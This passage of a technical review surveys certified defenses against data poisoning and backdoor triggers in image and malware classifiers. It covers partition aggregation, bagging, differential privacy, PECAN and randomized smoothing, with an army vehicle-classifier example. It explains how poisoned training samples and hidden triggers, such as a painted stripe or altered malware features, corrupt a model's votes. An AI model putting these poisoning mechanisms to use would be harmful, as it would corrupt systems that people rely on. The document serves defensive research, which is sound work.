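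For larger cases, Chen and colleagues write the attack as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

- Each training sample gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 if he doesn't.
- The variables may not add up to more than the attacker's budget.
- A base model counts as lost if its bag contains at least one poisoned sample. For every test input, the program takes the lost models' votes away from the winner and gives all lost models to the strongest rival.
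- The program looks for the choice of samples that changes the most predictions.

If the worst attack within the budget changes 1,500 of 10,000 predictions, then any such attack leaves at least 8,500 unchanged. To certify accuracy instead, the program counts only predictions that were correct before the attack.

Solving such a program exactly can take time that grows exponentially with its size, so Chen and colleagues also split the test set into small groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the damage. The total is still a valid guarantee because a real attacker must use the same attack on every group, and so cannot do more damage than this. When each group contains one input, the method gives the same result as the single-input certificate. In the image experiments, where the solver had two seconds per input, splitting usually gave better guarantees than using the whole test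 set at once, because the solver could not finish the full problem.

The gain depends on the attacker's budget. On a dataset of electricity prices, with 20 base models and the bags chosen by hash functions, the collective calculation reduced the number of predictions an attacker could change by 40% at a budget of one insertion or deletion and by 24% at a budget of five. At ten the reduction was close to zero, because an attacker with a large budget can usually find one attack that changes nearly every vulnerable prediction at once. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the number of correct predictions certified out of 10,000 rose from 5,864 to 6,147 at a budget of five, and from 4,705 to 5,113 at ten.

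The army could use such a figure to judge how badly a poisoned classifier might perform over a whole campaign. But like the older guarantees about average error, it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular photograph.

### Hash bagging

Chen and colleagues found a weakness in ordinary bagging when they applied their program to it. With 50 bags of 1,000 photographs drawn from a set of 50,000, the average photograph is in one bag, but by chance a few are in six or seven. An attacker who knows the bags can poison those few and reach more than half of the base models. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, a budget of five reduced the certified accuracy of ordinary bagging to zero.

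Hash bagging replaces the random draw with hash functions. One hash function divides the 50,000 photographs into 50 parts of about 1,000, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. To get 150 base models, the model builder uses three different hash functions, which produce three such divisions. An inserted photograph then reaches exactly one model in each division, or three of the 150. This makes the program much easier to solve, because its variables can stand for 150 models instead of 50,000 photographs. The certificate also holds with certainty, provided that training is reproducible.

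On Fashion-MNIST with 50 models and the same budget of five, single-input certificates covered 8,635 correct predictions out of 10,000 under hash bagging. The extra hash functions contributed little to this improvement. In the main image experiments, a single hash function produced all the parts, so the method was identical to Deep Partition Aggregation. When Chen and colleagues added more models on Fashion-MNIST while keeping the bags the same size, robustness peaked at this single-hash setting and then declined slightly.

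They also rank their certificates for ordinary bagging above Jia and colleagues' probabilistic certificate, but their own results don't always support this. In the Fashion-MNIST test where their certificates fell to zero, the probabilistic one still covered 6,557 correct predictions. This is probably because they assume the attacker knows which photographs are in which bags, whereas Jia and colleagues assume he must act before the bags are drawn. Whether a supplier could know the draw depends on how the model builder organizes the work.

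### Certificates from differentially private training

A different kind of certificate comes from research on privacy. Training is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result, so the result reveals almost nothing about that person. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defenses, points out that a model trained this way also cannot depend much on any one poisoned sample.

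Formally, a randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets T and U that differ by one inserted or deleted sample, and any set B of possible results,

P( M(T) is in B ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(U) is in B ) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. The usual way to achieve them is a training method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the model in many small steps, each based on a batch of samples. DP-SGD draws each batch at random, caps the size of the adjustment that any one sample can cause, and adds random noise to the total. The cap limits how much a poisoned photograph can change the model in each step, and the noise partly masks that change.

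The definition covers a change of one sample. Applying it r times extends it to r samples, which is known as group privacy. Suppose that training with ε = 0.3 produces a model that labels a certain photograph "truck" in 95% of runs and something else in 5%. If δ is small enough to ignore, inserting or deleting one sample can multiply the 5% by at most e^0.3, or about 1.35. A second change can multiply the result by at most 1.35 again. After seven changes, the other labels together have at most 41%, so "truck" still has a majority. After eight, the bound is 55% and a majority is no longer guaranteed, so the certified radius is 7.

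The weakness of this argument is that its bound grows exponentially with the number of poisoned samples. In bagging, the share of affected votes grows roughly in proportion to that number as long as most bags are clean.

Jia and colleagues credit Ma, Zhu and Hsu with the first certificate of this kind, in 2019. It gave a lower limit on expected accuracy over a test set. Jia and colleagues tested it on 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, with ε = 0.3. At 50 poisoned samples, its certified accuracy was zero, while bagging's was 96.95%. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues extended the approach to single inputs in 2023 with a better group-privacy analysis of DP-SGD.

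That analysis may contain an error. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, object that it doesn't account for the combined push of several poisoned samples on the model. If r of them land in the same batch, that push can be r times the cap for one sample. Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version for their own comparisons. If they are right, the radii that Liu and colleagues computed lack a valid proof.

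Their own method avoids the chain of r steps. For an attack of r changes, it directly computes how much the training results can differ for each split into insertions and deletions (r of one and none of the other, r − 1 and 1, and so on). It also uses the entire privacy profile, which lists the smallest possible δ for every ε, while older methods used coarser summaries. From this profile it derives the lowest share that the winner could have after the attack, and the lowest share that could go to classes other than the runner-up. If the two add up to more than 100%, the winner must still be ahead. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than the earlier analysis gave.

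An advantage of differentially private training is that every model learns from all 50,000 photographs. However, estimating the vote shares still requires training many models, each on the full dataset. Because the vote shares are estimated, the guarantee has a failure probability, as it does in bagging. The noise also tends to make each model less accurate.

The mathematics of the two approaches has begun to merge. Rose and Oprea measure how far an attack can shift the probabilities of the random training sets that reach the base models, and the certificate for bagging with replaced samples is a special case of their result. Their framework can also combine bagging with added noise. The framework assumes that the attacker neither inserts nor deletes samples, so it would not fully protect against a dishonest collection firm.

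## Do the guarantees cover backdoors with hidden triggers?

A certificate from partition aggregation or bagging covers one fixed input. A photograph of a tank with a white stripe on its turret is a different input from the same photograph without the stripe, so each has its own certified radius. A certificate covers the model's output on the striped photograph only if the army computes the radius on that photograph, rather than on the clean one.

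Suppose an attacker with help at both data suppliers plants 20 photographs of striped tanks labeled "bus", and each lands in a different one of the 50 parts. Suppose also that one such photograph is enough to make a base model label striped tanks as buses. The 20 corrupted models still recognize ordinary tanks and misclassify only those with stripes.

| Test photograph | Tank | Truck | Bus | Output | Certified radius |
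|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the stripe | 46 | 3 | 1 | tank | 21 |
| With the stripe | 20 | 4 | 26 | bus | 3 |

For the clean photograph, the 20 planted samples are within the radius of 21, so the certificate is valid and the output is correct. On the striped photograph, the 20 corrupted models vote for bus, and so do six uncorrupted models that misclassify the image because of the stripe. With unpoisoned training data, tank would have won by 40 votes to 6, which gives a radius of 16, and the 20 planted samples exceed it.

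An army that tests only on clean photographs would compute a radius of 21 and have no reason to worry. If it knew about the stripe, it could photograph striped tanks and compute the radius on those. But the attacker keeps the trigger secret, and nobody can test every possible mark, so a buyer cannot infer from certified accuracy on a clean test set that a model is safe from backdoors.

The army could also compute a radius for every photograph it receives in the field. From the striped tank's radius of 3, the operator would see that a few training samples could have decided the output. But photographs that have no trigger and are simply hard to classify also have small radii, so this warning would often be a false alarm.

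*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) classes partition aggregation and bagging as defenses against "trigger-less" attacks, which poison the training data but leave the test input unchanged. Certified defenses against evasion cover changes to the test input but assume the training data is clean. In the paper's experiments, a single backdoor attack on malware detectors broke one defense of each kind.

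### Certificates for the data and the input together

A certificate against backdoors has to let the attacker change both things at once. In the notation used earlier, it is a proof that

g(U, x′) = g(T, x) for every training set U within r samples of T, and every input x′ that an allowed trigger can make out of x.

If T is the honest data, the right-hand side is what an honestly trained classifier outputs for the tank without the stripe, and the left-hand side is what the poisoned classifier outputs for the tank with the stripe. The certificate now also limits the trigger, so the defender must decide in advance which triggers to cover, for example any change to at most 20 pixels. It still assumes that the attacker works through the training data, so it doesn't cover a model builder who plants a backdoor directly.

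Zhang and colleagues' method, PECAN, adds one step to Deep Partition Aggregation. The model builder splits the data with a hash function and trains one base model per part, as before. When a photograph arrives, an evasion certifier examines each base model separately and tries to prove that no allowed trigger could change that model's vote. If it can't find a proof, it marks the model as abstaining. The output is still the class with the most votes, but the radius assumes that the attacker controls every abstaining model:

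radius(x) = ⌊ (N1 − N2 − N3 − t) / 2 ⌋

Here N1 is the number of certified votes for the winner, N2 the number of certified votes for the runner-up, and N3 the number of abstaining models. The last term, t, is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. If an attacker poisons r samples, at least N1 − r models still vote for the winner whatever the trigger, while the runner-up can have at most N2 + r + N3 votes.

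The clean photograph received 46 votes for tank, 3 for truck and 1 for bus. Suppose the certifier proves that 34 of the tank votes and 2 of the truck votes are safe from the trigger, which leaves 14 models abstaining. Truck wins ties with tank, so the radius is (34 − 2 − 14 − 1) / 2 = 8.5, rounded down to 8, compared with 21 without the trigger. If the certifier failed on half of the models, there would be no certificate, even if none of the training data were poisoned.

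PECAN's radius therefore depends heavily on the evasion certifier. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, which computes a range for each class score over all the inputs that the trigger could produce. A vote is safe if the winning class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones, and the certifier abstains more often on deeper and more complicated networks, so they used plain four-layer networks on the image datasets, where the method they compared against used convolutional networks. The certifier would probably abstain much more often on a vehicle classifier that needs a deep network.

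In exchange, the certificate holds with certainty and covers inserted and deleted samples. It takes seconds to compute, and the army can reuse the same models for any number of photographs. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the certificate holds when the defender has only the poisoned data and the triggered input. If the poisoning and the trigger are both within the limits, the model gives the same output for the striped tank as an honestly trained model would have given for the tank without its stripe.

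Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against a real backdoor attack on malware detection, using the EMBER dataset of 600,000 training programs, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker changes the values of the features that matter most to the classifier in some of the harmless training programs, so that the model learns to treat the new values as a sign of harmless software. He then gives his malware the same values. PECAN reduced the attack's success rate from 66.37% to 1.18%, while the existing empirical defenses they tried failed with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned. The 1.18% was measured against one known attack, so it is weaker evidence than a certificate, but it suggests that the method is useful beyond what it can certify.

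### Giving each base model different pixels

Feature partition aggregation divides the features among the base models instead of the samples. Every base model trains on all the photographs but uses only its own share of the pixels. With 50 base models and photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, each model would use about 82 pixels. An attacker who changes the same 21 pixel positions in any number of training photographs, and again in the test photograph, affects at most 21 of the 50 models. Changing 21 votes could not overturn a vote of 46 to 3 to 1 for tank, even if the attacker had altered all 50,000 training photographs.

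This guarantee would be strong if the trigger always appeared in the same place, but a stripe painted on a turret moves around the frame with the tank. Over a few hundred photographs taken from different distances and angles, the stripe would probably touch pixels belonging to every base model. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that the method cannot handle dynamic backdoor attacks, which place different patches in different inputs. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker only modifies existing samples. Every base model learns from every photograph, so one inserted photograph could affect all 50 votes.

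### Hiding the trigger in noise

Other methods use randomized smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many random changes to its inputs. If the noise is much stronger than the trigger, a noisy photograph with the trigger looks almost the same as one without it, so the average prediction can't differ much.

*RAB* (2020) applied this idea to backdoors. The model builder adds random Gaussian noise to every image in the training set, trains a model on the result, and repeats this many times with new noise. The test image gets noise as well, and the models vote. The certificate limits the total size of the attack, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the pixel changes. In the usual formula for Gaussian noise, this total can be as large as

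σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p1 and p2 are the vote shares of the two leading classes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.

The formula has no separate limit on the number of poisoned images, which is a serious weakness. If the attacker changes each of m training images and the test image by 1, the total change is √(m + 1), which grows as he poisons more images. The noise has to grow with it, and too much noise makes the images unrecognizable.

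BagFlip, an earlier method by the three researchers behind PECAN, combines bagging with noise. Each base model trains on a random bag of the training data, which contains few or no poisoned samples. The model builder also replaces some of the features and labels in the bag, and some of the features of the test input, with random values. If pixels are black or white and each one flips with a probability of 20%, an attacker who alters one pixel can make any particular noisy image at most four times as likely.

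BagFlip's guarantee holds if the attacker changes no more than a set number of features, whatever the size of each change. That suits malware features and black-and-white images better than color photographs, where a faint change to every pixel would count as thousands of changes. BagFlip also treats the label as another feature with the same set of possible values. Rose and Oprea point out that it therefore can't certify against changed labels if there are ten classes but only two pixel values. Zhang and colleagues add that the noise BagFlip uses greatly reduces accuracy on some datasets and that certification takes hours.

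### Four limits on the attacker

Rose and Oprea's framework, partly funded by the US Army's research laboratory, lets the defender state four limits separately:

- the number of training samples that the attacker alters
- the size of the change to each altered image
- the size of the change to its label, which in practice usually means whether he may change it
- the size of the change to the test image

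For one photograph, the guarantee might be that the output stays the same even if an attacker changes 50 training photographs by at most 0.5 each, keeps their labels correct, and adds a trigger of at most 0.5 to the test photograph. These limits trade off, so the output may withstand more altered training photographs if the triggers are fainter. Rose and Oprea therefore describe a region of attacks that the classifier withstands, whereas earlier methods report a single radius.

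The training procedure draws a bag of samples at random, adds noise to each image, and trains a base model on the result. If the attacker may also change labels, the procedure also replaces some labels at random. At test time, every base model receives its own noisy copy of the photograph and votes.

Rose and Oprea certify the vote by comparing the probability distribution of noisy training bags and test images that the base models would receive without the attack to the distribution they would receive with it. A divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. If it is small, the attack can't have changed the vote shares much, no matter how the models learn.

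There are too many possible bags to compare one by one, but they can be grouped by how many poisoned samples they contain, because the largest possible difference depends only on that number. The overall difference is then at most the average of the groups' largest possible differences, weighted by how common each group is.

For example, the army's model builder draws bags of 1,000 from the 50,000 photographs and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.75 to pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. Rose and Oprea used the same bag size and noise level in one of their CIFAR-10 tests. The attacker has altered 50 training photographs by up to 0.5 each and adds a trigger of the same size to the test photograph.

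| Poisoned photographs in the bag | Share of bags | Largest shift in vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 26 points |
| 1 | 37% | 36 points |
| 2 | 18% | 44 points |
| 3 | 6% | 50 points |
| 4 or more | 2% | about 55 points |

The trigger in the test photograph can cause a shift of up to 26 points even in a bag without poisoned photographs. The weighted average across bags is 35 points, so the winner stays the same if it leads by more than about 70 points. Plain bagging with the same bags would certify nothing, even without a trigger, because 63% of the bags contain a poisoned photograph and its proof assumes the attacker controls the votes from all of them.

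The table uses the simplest measure of difference, which overstates how much classes with few votes can gain. If the attacker changed only the test photograph, this measure would allow a class with 1% of the votes to gain 26 points and reach 27%, but with Gaussian noise it could reach only about 5%. Rose and Oprea's certificates account for this by using measures called hockey-stick divergences, which contain the same information as the privacy profile that Saxena and colleagues use for differentially private training.

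Rose and Oprea also show how to rederive a method from Saxena and colleagues that needs less computation. It trains one model on each fixed part of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, and adds noise only to the test image. With 50 parts and the same faint trigger, a vote of 92% for tank and 6% for truck would survive 11 planted photographs by the simple calculation, provided that the noise did not lower tank's share. The model builder has to train only 50 models, and because of the hash function, the guarantee can also cover insertions and deletions.

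### Results on digits and small photographs

Rose and Oprea compared RAB with the new method on the same 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, allowing the attacker to change each poisoned image and the test image by 1 each. RAB certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. The new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% poisoned, which is about 260 images.

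RAB's formula explains the difference. With σ = 1, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models allows a total change of only about 3, after the correction for estimating the vote shares. That is enough to cover seven poisoned images and a trigger. Covering 260 images would require a σ of more than 5, which is over five times the difference between black and white and would make every digit unrecognizable. In the new method, a bag of 100 contains on average about two of the 260 poisoned images, so the noise has to mask far fewer poisoned images.

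Still, more than half of the test digits had no certificate at 2%, on a task with only two classes. Rose and Oprea also used very strong noise for the digits (σ = 0.75 and σ = 1), so a typical random change to a pixel was close to the full difference between black and white. Large, simple shapes like a 1 and a 7 can stay recognizable under that much noise, but it might well erase the finer details that distinguish a distant truck from a distant tank.

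For CIFAR-10, they lowered the noise to 0.5 and 0.75 and the permitted change to 0.5 per image, and trained on bags of 1,000. They used only 1,000 base models, compared with 10,000 for the digits. Each photograph must pass through all 1,000, which would be a heavy load for a computer in a vehicle or drone.

The attacker in these backdoor experiments could not change any labels, so the experiments don't cover the attack on the army's data, in which striped tanks are labeled "bus". Rose and Oprea also tested attackers who change both images and labels, but without a trigger in the test image. Adding noise to images and labels gave better results than plain bagging only on the two-class tasks, not on the full ten classes of CIFAR-10. On the 1s and 7s, the certificates covered attacks on up to 3.5% of the training data. Rose and Oprea explain that a noisy image still contains a lot of information,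 but a training sample has just one label, and replacing it at random destroys the only thing the model has to learn from.

### Would a painted stripe fit within the limit?

A change of 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 photograph is tiny. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in all. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by about 0.009, roughly two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. He could instead change one color value of one pixel by half its range. Under the limit of 1 for handwritten digits, he can turn a single pixel from black to white.

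A painted stripe changes a photograph by much more than the limit. Suppose the white stripe on the turret covers eight pixels of a 32 × 32 photograph and raises each pixel's three color values by half their range. The size of this change is the square root of 24 × 0.5², or about 2.4, almost five times the limit. In a 224 × 224 photograph, the same stripe would produce a change of about 17.

A more generous limit would not help at these noise levels. Even with unpoisoned training data and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, noise with σ = 0.75 can certify a change to the test photograph of at most about 1.6, given the error probability and number of test images in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The small stripe exceeds that, and covering it would take σ of about 1.2, more than the full range of a color value. A classifier can tolerate stronger noise in larger photographs because it can average over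 neighboring pixels, so the permitted trigger could grow with the resolution. Rose and Oprea tested only small images, and it is unclear whether the limit would grow fast enough.

The limit on changes to training images is less of a problem. When Rose and Oprea tested attacks without a trigger on handwritten digits, raising the permitted change per image from 1 to 2 removed almost all of the benefit of adding noise. The certificate was then nearly the same as the one for plain bagging, which allows any change to the altered images. A defender who expects large changes can therefore rely on small bags to protect the training data. In the army's example, the certificate would require a lead of 79 points if an attacker replaced 10 photographs with completely different ones and added a trigger of 0.5 to the test photograph. Nothing similar protects the test photograph, because every base model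 processes it.

A limit on the number of changed pixels describes paint better, because it allows any color. The eight-pixel stripe would count as eight pixels, or 24 color values, however bright it was. PECAN can use such a limit, but the defender has to guess how many pixels the mark will cover, and the same stripe covers more pixels when the tank is closer to the camera. The more pixels the defender allows, the more base models will abstain, and there may be no certificate for a mark that covers much of the turret.

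## How many poisoned samples can be certified in practice, and why so few?

Published certificates typically cover about one poisoned training image in 5,000 for small photographs of everyday objects, and nearly one in 100 for handwritten digits, which are much easier to learn.

The table below lists results for image classifiers trained only on the possibly poisoned data. Clean accuracy is the accuracy when nobody has tampered with the training set. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits. The ImageNet rows come from *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), which uses 1.28 million photographs, each reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, in 1,000 classes.

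| Data | Method | Training images | Base models | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Radius as share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep Partition Aggregation | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | Deep Partition Aggregation | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 0.85% |
| MNIST | Finite Aggregation | 60,000 | 38,400 | 95.94% | at least 400 | at least 0.67% |
| MNIST | Bagging | 60,000 | 1,000 | at least 91.1% | at least 100 | at least 0.17% |
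| German traffic signs | Deep Partition Aggregation | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 0.05% |
| German traffic signs | Deep Partition Aggregation | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 0.01% |
| German traffic signs | Finite Aggregation | 39,209 | 1,600 | 88.64% | 15 to 23 | 0.04% to 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep Partition Aggregation | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep Partition Aggregation | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 0.01% |
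| CIFAR-10 | Deep Partition Aggregation | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none | none |
| CIFAR-10 | Finite Aggregation | 50,000 | 1,600 | 70.44% | at least 10 | at least 0.02% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Deep Partition Aggregation | 1,281,167 | 3 | 35.92% | none | none |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Deep Partition Aggregation | 1,281,167 | 16 | 18.29% | none | none |

The other Deep Partition Aggregation results come from Levine and Feizi, the Finite Aggregation results from Wang and colleagues, and the bagging result from Jia and colleagues. The entries with "at least" or a range follow from certified accuracies at particular attack sizes. For example, Finite Aggregation certified 50.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images against ten insertions or deletions, so its median radius on that dataset is at least 10.

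These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and later methods may certify more. None of the four datasets consists of overhead or military imagery, so the results give only a rough idea of what an army's vehicle classifier would achieve.

An attacker targeting one type of vehicle can put all his poisoned images into one class, where they make up a larger share than they would of the whole training set. Levine and Feizi note that the traffic-sign dataset averages fewer than 1,000 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. A radius of 20 is therefore about 2.2% of an average traffic-sign class, while a radius of 9 is about 0.18% of a CIFAR-10 class.

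### Comparing the methods

Jia and colleagues used bagging, with bags of 100 images, to certify 91.1% of the MNIST test images against 100 tampered training images. Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 base models certified 92.11% at an attack size of 100, so the two methods were close against an attacker who adds images. A replaced image counts as two changes under Deep Partition Aggregation, so its certified accuracy against 100 replaced images is the figure for an attack size of 200, which was 86.45%, lower than bagging's 91.1%.

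On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues rank Deep Partition Aggregation clearly above bagging. It certified more than 46% of the test images at an attack size of 10 and about 34% at 20, while bagging certified less than 40% and less than 25%. The comparison uses each method's own definition of attack size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bagging's definition is somewhat more general, but argue that the most practical attack is planting samples, which is counted the same way under both definitions.

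Better vote counting has raised these numbers only modestly. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, Finite Aggregation increased certified accuracy at an attack size of ten from 46.44% to 50.31%, but it required training 32 times as many base models. *Run-Off Election* reports a further gain of up to 4.73 percentage points on the same dataset. Certified accuracy there falls by two or three points with each additional poisoned image, so a gain of that size lets the defense tolerate about two more poisoned images at the same certified accuracy. Averaging several networks on each part before the run-off helps more, and in the most favorable setting it gave a certified accuracy 27 points above that of Finite Aggregation.

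### Why more base models can certify less

The largest possible radius is half the number of base models, so one way to certify more poisoned samples is to train more models. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 base models raised the median radius from 448 to 509 and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 points. Each of the 3,000 models was trained on about 20 images, roughly two of each digit. Individually, the models classified an average of 49.54% of the test images correctly. Voting together, they classified 93.36% correctly.

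Classifying object photographs is much harder with so few training examples. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, each base model trained on about 1,000 images and was 56.39% accurate. With 250 parts, each trained on 200 images and accuracy fell to 35.17%. With 1,000 parts, each trained on 50 images and accuracy fell to 23.20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

The winner's lead shrinks as accuracy falls. A radius of 9 requires a lead of at least 18 votes, which is 36% of the votes when there are 50 models. With 250 models, the median radius of 5 corresponds to a lead of only 10 to 12 votes, or less than 5%. There were five times as many votes, but the typical lead as a share of them fell by more than a factor of five.

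With 1,000 models, the vote is correct on only 44.52% of test images even without an attack, so certified accuracy is below 50% at every attack size and there is no median radius. Some individual images may have large radii, since a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would certify about 500 changes.

Larger ensembles also have an advantage that the median doesn't show. At an attack size of 10, 50 models certified 46.44% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 250 models certified 44.31%. At an attack size of 20, the figures were 19.36% and 34.01%. At an attack size of 50, the smaller ensemble could certify nothing, because its largest possible radius is 25, while the larger one still certified 13.55%. An army that expected about 50 planted photographs would prefer 250 models to 50, although it would have a proof for only about one test image in seven.

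### The cost in ordinary accuracy

An ordinary neural network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images classifies more than 90% of the test images correctly. The 50-model vote classified 70.16% correctly, so it made about three times as many mistakes. The army would have to accept this higher error rate whether or not anyone had poisoned the data, in exchange for a guarantee that typically covers nine planted images.

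Wang and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet. One ordinary network classified 52.53% of the test photographs correctly. An ensemble of three base models, each trained on a third of the data, classified 35.92% correctly. Accuracy fell to 32.06% with four models, 25.96% with seven, 23.57% with nine and 18.29% with sixteen. Every ensemble scored below 50%, so none has a median certified radius. The sixteen-model ensemble can certify its prediction on any photograph against at most eight insertions or deletions, about 0.0006% of the training set.

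The base models were also smaller than the ordinary network. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network's layers by the square root of the number of base models, because computation grows roughly with the square of the width. The smaller size explains little of the loss in accuracy. A network as narrow as those in the four-model ensemble reached 50.72% accuracy when trained on the full dataset, but only 24.02% when trained on a quarter of it. Some of that drop may come from shorter training, because every network made 20 passes over its own data, so one with a quarter of the data took a quarter as many training steps.

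Computing power was not the main constraint. Training all 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single ordinary network. The ensemble was slower to run, taking 119 seconds to classify the 50,000 test photographs compared with 15 seconds for the single network, though larger batches narrowed the gap. Earlier experiments used full-sized networks for every part, which made these defenses seem to need more computing power than they do.

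### How many base models a dataset supports

Wang and Feizi propose estimating how many parts a model builder can split a dataset into without losing much accuracy. Their estimate, the data-to-complexity ratio, is the size of the dataset divided by the number of samples one model needs to reach the accuracy the builder wants. If the army's model builder finds that a network trained on 1,000 photographs is accurate enough, a dataset of 50,000 supports about 50 base models. If the network needs 10,000 photographs, the dataset supports five, and no certificate can exceed a radius of two.

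He can find out by training just one network on a small part of the data. On ImageNet, one of the 16 base models took 0.2 hours to train. The accuracy of a single base model then serves as a cautious forecast of the accuracy of the vote. This forecast was reasonable on ImageNet with three parts, where voting added only three points, but it would have been far too low on MNIST, where voting raised accuracy from about 50% to 93%.

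The answer also depends on how fine the classifier's distinctions must be. Wang and Feizi repeated their measurements, this time counting a prediction as correct if the true class was among the 100 highest-ranked out of 1,000. The ordinary network then scored 97.03%, and the 16 base models scored 83.17%. By the same logic, a classifier that only separates tanks from trucks and buses should support more base models, and therefore larger certified radii, than one that has to identify the exact model of tank.

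### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that even the best defense can tolerate only a limited number of poisoned samples in a given training set. Suppose the best possible learning method needs n clean samples to classify a certain input correctly. They conjecture that, with a training set of N samples, any defense can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones for that input.

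The formal version of the conjecture concerns a single input x and a required success rate, such as 90%. The number n is the smallest number of random clean samples with which some learning method reaches that rate on x. The attacker knows what kind of data the honest sources produce and may insert and delete samples. The conjecture is that, for every learning method and every training-set size N, the attacker can reduce the chance of a correct answer on x to that of a random guess with an average of at most c × N/n insertions and deletions, where c is a constant.

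The intuition is that a learner needs about n samples to learn the basics of the task. If one sample in n is poisoned, a random selection of n samples will contain one poisoned sample on average, so the learner can't reliably get a clean set of that size.

Suppose 1,000 random photographs from the army's collection are just enough to learn to recognize a particular truck. If the collection has 50,000 photographs, N/n is 50, so the conjectured ceiling is about 50 poisoned photographs, multiplied by the unknown constant. Doubling the collection to 100,000 would double the ceiling, as would a learning method that needed only 500 photographs.

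Gao and colleagues had already shown that learning can withstand an attack if the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the training set. Under the conjecture, which is more specific, the defense must fail when the poisoned share of the data reaches around 1/n.

### Where the conjecture is proved

Wang and colleagues prove their result for three simplified tasks. In each, every learner needs at least some number n of clean samples, and an attacker can defeat every learner by changing roughly 1/n of the data.

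- **Naming known groups.** The learner can already sort vehicles perfectly into k types but doesn't know which name belongs to which type. It needs on the order of k samples to see a labeled example of the type in question. With ten types, an attacker who exchanges the labels "tank" and "bus" changes about a fifth of the data. The result looks exactly like honest data from a world in which the two names have the opposite meaning.
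- **Pure memorization.** There are m inputs with unrelated labels, such as 10,000 registration numbers that each belong to an arbitrary military unit. A learner has to see a number before it can know the unit. In a training set of 50,000 entries, each number appears about five times, so an attacker only has to tamper with about five entries to change one answer.
- **Bell-shaped clusters.** The samples of each of k classes scatter evenly around an unknown center. Let Δ be a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the input is almost as close to the second-nearest center as to the nearest. A learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ samples, and changing a share of the data on the order of Δ/k defeats it. Borderline inputs are therefore both harder to learn and easier to poison.

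These proofs assume that if someone swapped two labels throughout the training set, the learner would swap them in its answers too. This excludes learners that ignore the data, such as one that always answers "tank".

The paper also gives a more general argument. Suppose the same photograph has different correct labels in two possible worlds, and the data from those worlds differ by a small share δ. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker who changes an average of δ × N samples can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, and the ceiling remains unproven for neural networks and photographs of vehicles. Learning a real task might take far more than 1/δ samples, in which case this attack would need more than N/n changes, while the conjecture requires an attack that needs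 only about N/n.

If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. A model builder who splits N samples into parts of n gets N/n base models. If the correct class leads by a fixed share of the votes, the radius is that share times N/n, divided by two and rounded down. The army's vote of 31 to 12 to 7 gives a lead of 38%, and with N/n = 50 this yields the radius of 9. The constant factor can still matter a great deal to a buyer, because the conjecture doesn't rule out a defense that would certify 30 changes in the same situation.

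### Rare targets

Because the n samples are drawn at random from the whole training set, n is large for anything that rarely appears there. Suppose the army adds mobile missile launchers to its list of vehicles but has only 50 photographs of them among its 50,000. If a network needs 20 examples to recognize a launcher, it takes about 20,000 random photographs to find that many. N/n is then 2.5, and the ceiling is on the order of two or three poisoned photographs. If trucks make up a third of the collection and also require 20 examples, 60 random photographs are enough, and N/n is 833.

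In this simple case, N/n equals the number of photographs of the class divided by the number a learner needs. Another 50 photographs of launchers would double the ceiling for launchers, but another 50,000 photographs of trucks would not change it.

Deep Partition Aggregation has the same limit. If a hash function spread the 50 launcher photographs over 50 parts, about 18 of the base models would be trained on no launcher photographs, and most of the others on one or two. To give each model 20 examples, the model builder could make only two parts, or perhaps three with slightly fewer examples. With three base models, the method can certify at most one insertion or deletion, and only when all three agree.

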